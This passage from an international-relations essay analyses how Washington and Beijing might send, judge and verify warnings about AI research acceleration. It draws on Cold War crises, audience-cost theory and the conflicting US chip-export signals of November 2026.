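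Washington could reduce the confusion by handing over a dated list of planned steps with the warning. In spring 1984, some American officials thought it wise to tell Moscow about future nuclear exercises. Washington should also point out what has changed since last year, because calling Able Archer routine would not have explained its new message formats. The list would help only if Washington kept to it, since the rival government would study any unannounced change closely.

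The warning also has to reach somebody who can judge it. The two countries' AI dialogue began inside their trade consultations, so a message about AI acceleration might go first to officials who work on tariffs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 still had no publicly named staff two months later. The American system had the same weakness in 1983, when intercepts about the Soviet air army in Poland never reached the NATO intelligence centre that should have warned commanders, because the centre had no access to reports that secret. Each government could name a technical officer who must confirm receipt of a warning about AI and may ask the other side's technical officer questions.

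### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI warning is a deliberate message whose sender can explain it and answer questions, but NATO did not intend Able Archer as a message to Moscow. A government could also spend months examining a claim about the speed of research, whereas radar crews had minutes in 1995 and Perroots had days. On the other hand, events quickly settled whether an attack was coming in 1983 and 1995, while a government that misread a warning about AI acceleration could go on misreading it for years.

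The Soviets feared American intentions, so Reagan could address that fear by saying that nobody planned an attack and acting accordingly. A receiver's promises can't calm a sender that fears what is happening in its own laboratories. Doing nothing was also the right response to the Soviet alert, because neither side was about to attack. If a warning about AI acceleration is true, a receiver that waits, as Perroots did, will lose time it needs for its own precautions.

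The danger of pre-emption carries over better to AI. The National Interest's *Russia And America Barely Avoided An Horrific Nuclear War In 1983* quotes the board as observing that Soviet military writers saw an overwhelming advantage in launching massed nuclear strikes first, so misperception could easily cause "a strong, ill-founded reaction". A government that took an AI warning to mean that its rival would soon dominate might likewise sabotage the rival's data centres before it was too late. The sender could then detect intruders in its laboratories' networks and have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing whether they meant to check the warning or destroy the machines.

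## Public and private warnings, and contradictory voices

A government can give its warning in a speech or in a private note, and the receiver may interpret the same words differently in each. A president who announces on television that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research is also addressing voters, investors and allies, while a private note between governments reaches only a few officials. Many political scientists have thought public statements more believable, because a leader who goes back on one has to face the public. They developed this argument to explain threats of war, and it doesn't fit warnings about AI well.

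### Audience costs

An audience cost is the harm a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. James Fearon introduced the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Suppose a leader would lose 15 by fighting and 5 by quietly giving way. The leader will give way, and the rival knows it. If the leader has threatened war on television, and voters would add 12 to the loss from retreating, giving way means losing 17. Fighting is now the smaller loss, so the rival should believe the threat.

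In Fearon's model, retreating hurts a leader more the longer a public crisis lasts. Leaders who don't want to fight tend to back down early, so each day the other side holds on gives a rival more reason to think it will fight. Eventually both leaders may have so much to lose by retreating that they prefer war. Fearon also expected democracies to send clearer signals, because voters can remove a leader.

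Survey experiments support part of this. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president who let one country invade another. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher if the president had first threatened to use force. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that the penalty was much smaller if the president said new information had changed his mind. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that people also punish a president for threatening force, whether or not he follows through.

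The historical evidence is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), argue that leaders usually avoid threats too clear to back out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. They also doubt that authoritarian rivals understand the pressure voters put on a democratic leader. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

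These findings are compatible. Voters may dislike empty threats, but this makes a threat credible only if the rival government knows they do and thinks the leader can't explain away a retreat. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they were there, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care". Kennedy felt bound by his words, but they had not stopped Khrushchev, who had already begun the operation.

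### When the punishment is for being wrong

A leader who warns about AI acceleration has made no threat to back down from. Voters could punish the leader only if they learned that the warning was wrong.

Even a serious error may do a leader little political harm. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding biological and chemical weapons. American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion and published their main report about a month before the November 2004 presidential election, which George W. Bush still won. The false claim probably hurt the credibility of later American warnings more than it hurt Bush. In February 2022 a reporter at the State Department still brought up Iraq when officials warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine.

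A penalty for error could still help if it were large and likely. Suppose a leader gains 10 from being believed and loses 30 if the public discovers that the warning was false, which happens to half of false warnings. A bluffer expects to lose 15 and stays quiet. A leader who thinks the warning is 70% likely to be true expects to lose 4.5 and gives it. Any leader who gives it must think it is more than one-third likely to be true. But if the public would discover only one in ten false warnings, even a bluffer expects to lose just 3, and the receiver learns nothing from the warning being public.

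The lower figure seems closer to the AI case. If progress turned out slower than the leader had warned, the leader could say that precautions had worked or that a chip shortage had slowed development. Levendusky and Horowitz's result suggests that voters would accept a reasonable excuse.

A public warning could also hurt the leader politically because his supporters don't want to hear it. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, so he would embarrass himself by announcing that its progress had become dangerous. But this embarrassment is a sunk cost, which a bluffing president would also bear, so most of the speech's credibility would come from his known dislike of restrictions.

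Fearon's argument works better for public promises about the sender's own conduct. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the White House met the signatories of its voluntary accord in early December 2026. The companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want the independent committee that will oversee the teams to meet by 31 January 2027. Beijing can check whether they keep to these dates. Few American voters would punish a missed date, but a government that wanted to use the audience mechanism could make a larger promise of the same kind, such as a date for limiting its own training runs.

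China's leaders also have domestic audiences. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that powerful insiders can punish an authoritarian leader for backing down. Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises with the United States in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013). Beijing allowed protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which made concessions harder, but prevented them after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. Few people would march over the speed of AI research, so Beijing could hardly use protests to support a warning about it.

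### The case for a private warning

A public warning also makes it harder for the receiver to act. Shuhei Kurizaki made this argument about threats in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). A leader who gives in to a public threat looks weak at home, but can present a concession to a private threat as a free choice. A private threat may therefore work as well as a public one even if it is less credible, because it is easier for the other side to give in.

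Suppose a precaution would do China 4 units of harm but prevent 20 if the American warning is true. Beijing should act if it thinks the warning is more than 20% likely to be true. If the warning is public, and appearing to obey Washington would do Beijing another 4 units of harm, the threshold rises to 40%. Suppose also that a public warning would raise Beijing's belief to 35% and a private one only to 25%. Beijing would then act only on the private warning, even though it would find the public one more credible.

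Kurizaki's historical case is the Alaska boundary dispute of 1903. Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would enforce the American line if a tribunal failed to settle the dispute. The British judge then sided with the three American members, and the result looked like a legal ruling. The judge always maintained that he had decided on the law, so it is hard to say how much the threat mattered.

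A private sender also has no public audience to please, so a private note needs no boasting or blame. Amodei's essay, by contrast, included a remark about keeping America's lead, and Moscow's 1977 warning about South Africa came with a press statement.

Sending a secret message can also be risky. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that a state acting in secret still spends resources and risks escalation, and may suffer at home if the secret comes out. During Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, for example, Henry Kissinger privately briefed a Chinese marshal on the Soviet forces facing China. The Chinese had reason to suspect his motives, since Washington gained if China feared the Soviet Union. But Nixon was due in Moscow in May, and the Chinese could have damaged that summit by leaking the briefing.

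A private warning from Trump could be more believable than one from a president who talks about AI risk all the time. If Trump told Xi that American laboratories had frightened him, Xi could embarrass him by publishing it.

The main weakness of a private message is that the sender can disown it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months but that the promise had to stay secret. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev recording the deal, Kennedy handed it back. The missiles were gone by April 1963, but American officials denied for decades that they had made a deal. Secrecy let President Kennedy make a concession without appearing to yield, but it also meant that Khrushchev could not have proved the promise was made.

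The unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI already has a milder version of this problem. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only human control of AI, with no specific limits on military systems. Either government could later claim that the agreement was narrower than the other remembers.

The two governments could reduce this risk by signing a record of each warning and each keeping a copy. The sender could also publish the warning's digital fingerprint, like the ones for research logs, so that the receiver could prove what the warning said in a dispute.

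### Washington in November 2026

A government receiving a warning may also hear several officials contradict each other, or one official pursue two aims that seem incompatible, and Beijing heard both within two weeks.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times, he wanted to show how two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He added that their interests would not always coincide. He also mentioned the planned exchange of testing practice in the speech.

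Three days later he criticised another part of his own government. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called it an unusually public rebuke. Bessent said that four departments and offices, including his own, had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on an export control list. He complained that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the day before, in a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage, which Beijing denies.

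On 16 November the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to AI chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington sees as likely routes for diverting chips to China.

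The bureau that issued the rule publicly credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of a split inside the government. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said it was unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from the rule and that the public disagreements sent China an ambiguous signal, according to *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, UA.News' summary of a South China Morning Post report. In *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, Horsley (2026) quotes Trump describing one view in his cabinet as not wanting to "insult China" and the other as going "down and dirty", and declining to call either wrong or right.

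China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures and called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi the same day, after telling the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States led the world in "superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Yet in the Chinese account of the meeting, he called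 for cooperation on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent changed his tone, saying that no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were needed and playing down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

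### Three ways to read the sequence

| How Beijing could read it | What supports the reading | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insincerity: the safety talks are cover for holding China back | The rule came six days after the speech and took effect on the day of the summit | A government trying to lull Beijing would probably have waited until after the summit |
| Ordinary competition alongside real concern | Bessent described both in one speech | Trump rejected global rules that might limit the danger |
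| Disunity: nobody speaks for the whole government | The bureau disowned its own rule, and the president endorsed neither camp | Bessent both pushed for the rule and runs the AI dialogue |

The timing supports the charge of insincerity less than it seems. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a small group working on such a rule in late August, before Xi's visit to Washington. Sceptical advisers and Trump's courtship of Xi slowed the rule down, and Bessent got his way only hours before leaving for Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). So Bessent may not have known on 10 November whether the rule would come out. But he had spent months pressing for it, and a Chinese official who had trusted his friendly speech could fairly feel misled.

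Some Chinese commentary favours disunity as the explanation. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. The bureau's disclaimer is good evidence for disunity. Suppose Chinese analysts initially assign a 30% probability to insincerity, 40% to competition with real concern and 30% to disunity. If a bureau would disown its rule 40% of the time in a divided government and 5% of the time otherwise, the disclaimer should raise their probability of disunity to about 77%.

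But the officials were fighting over chips, so Beijing can learn little from the split about whether Washington takes AI risk seriously. Bessent seems to fit the second reading best. He wants to deny China computing power and to have a channel for emergencies, and a government can sincerely hold both aims.

Governments have guessed wrong before about why a rival's messages conflict. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter offering a way out of the missile crisis, and the next day Moscow broadcast a tougher demand that included the missiles in Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), found that Khrushchev had changed the terms himself because he had come to think an American invasion less likely. Kennedy didn't need to know why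 the messages differed to answer the first publicly and deal with the second privately through his brother.

Beijing could likewise accept the offers it likes without deciding which American speaks for the rest. This would work for notices of AI incidents but not for a request that China slow its research, because an insincere American government would cheat, a divided one might go back on its promise, and Trump has publicly ruled out the kind of rules that could bind both sides.

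### Beijing seen from Washington

Chinese statements also combine safety with competition. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which could offer poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In October China's commerce ministry protested against an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. In the same statement it asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue and said China placed equal emphasis on development and security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In Shenzhen Xi again called for cooperation on AI risks. None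 of these statements offered to slow Chinese laboratories.

An American who suspects Xi is insincere can point out that he risks little by proposing global rules that Trump has promised to block. The proposal would be better evidence of sincerity if Washington might accept it, and the same is true of an offer of inspection. Cooperation would also help Chinese companies win customers abroad. But Xi could want those customers and still worry about losing control of AI, and the commerce ministry's phrase about development and security covers both.

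Beijing can see from the quarrels in Washington which departments want what, but American officials have a harder time seeing disagreements within the Chinese government. Chinese ministries rarely criticise each other in public, and Ding's account of the embassy in Kyiv suggests that dissent inside the system is risky too. If officials cannot safely contradict a policy, their agreement is weak evidence that they believe in it. American officials may therefore think Chinese policy is more coherent than it is.

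The next meeting would give both sides a reason to avoid hard subjects. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). With tariffs to settle, each president would probably speak warmly of cooperation on AI whatever he thought of the danger. A private warning that put the truce at risk would be harder to dismiss. But iDNES.cz reported that in early December Trump still did not share the fear of losing control of AI and maintained that its development could not be slowed.
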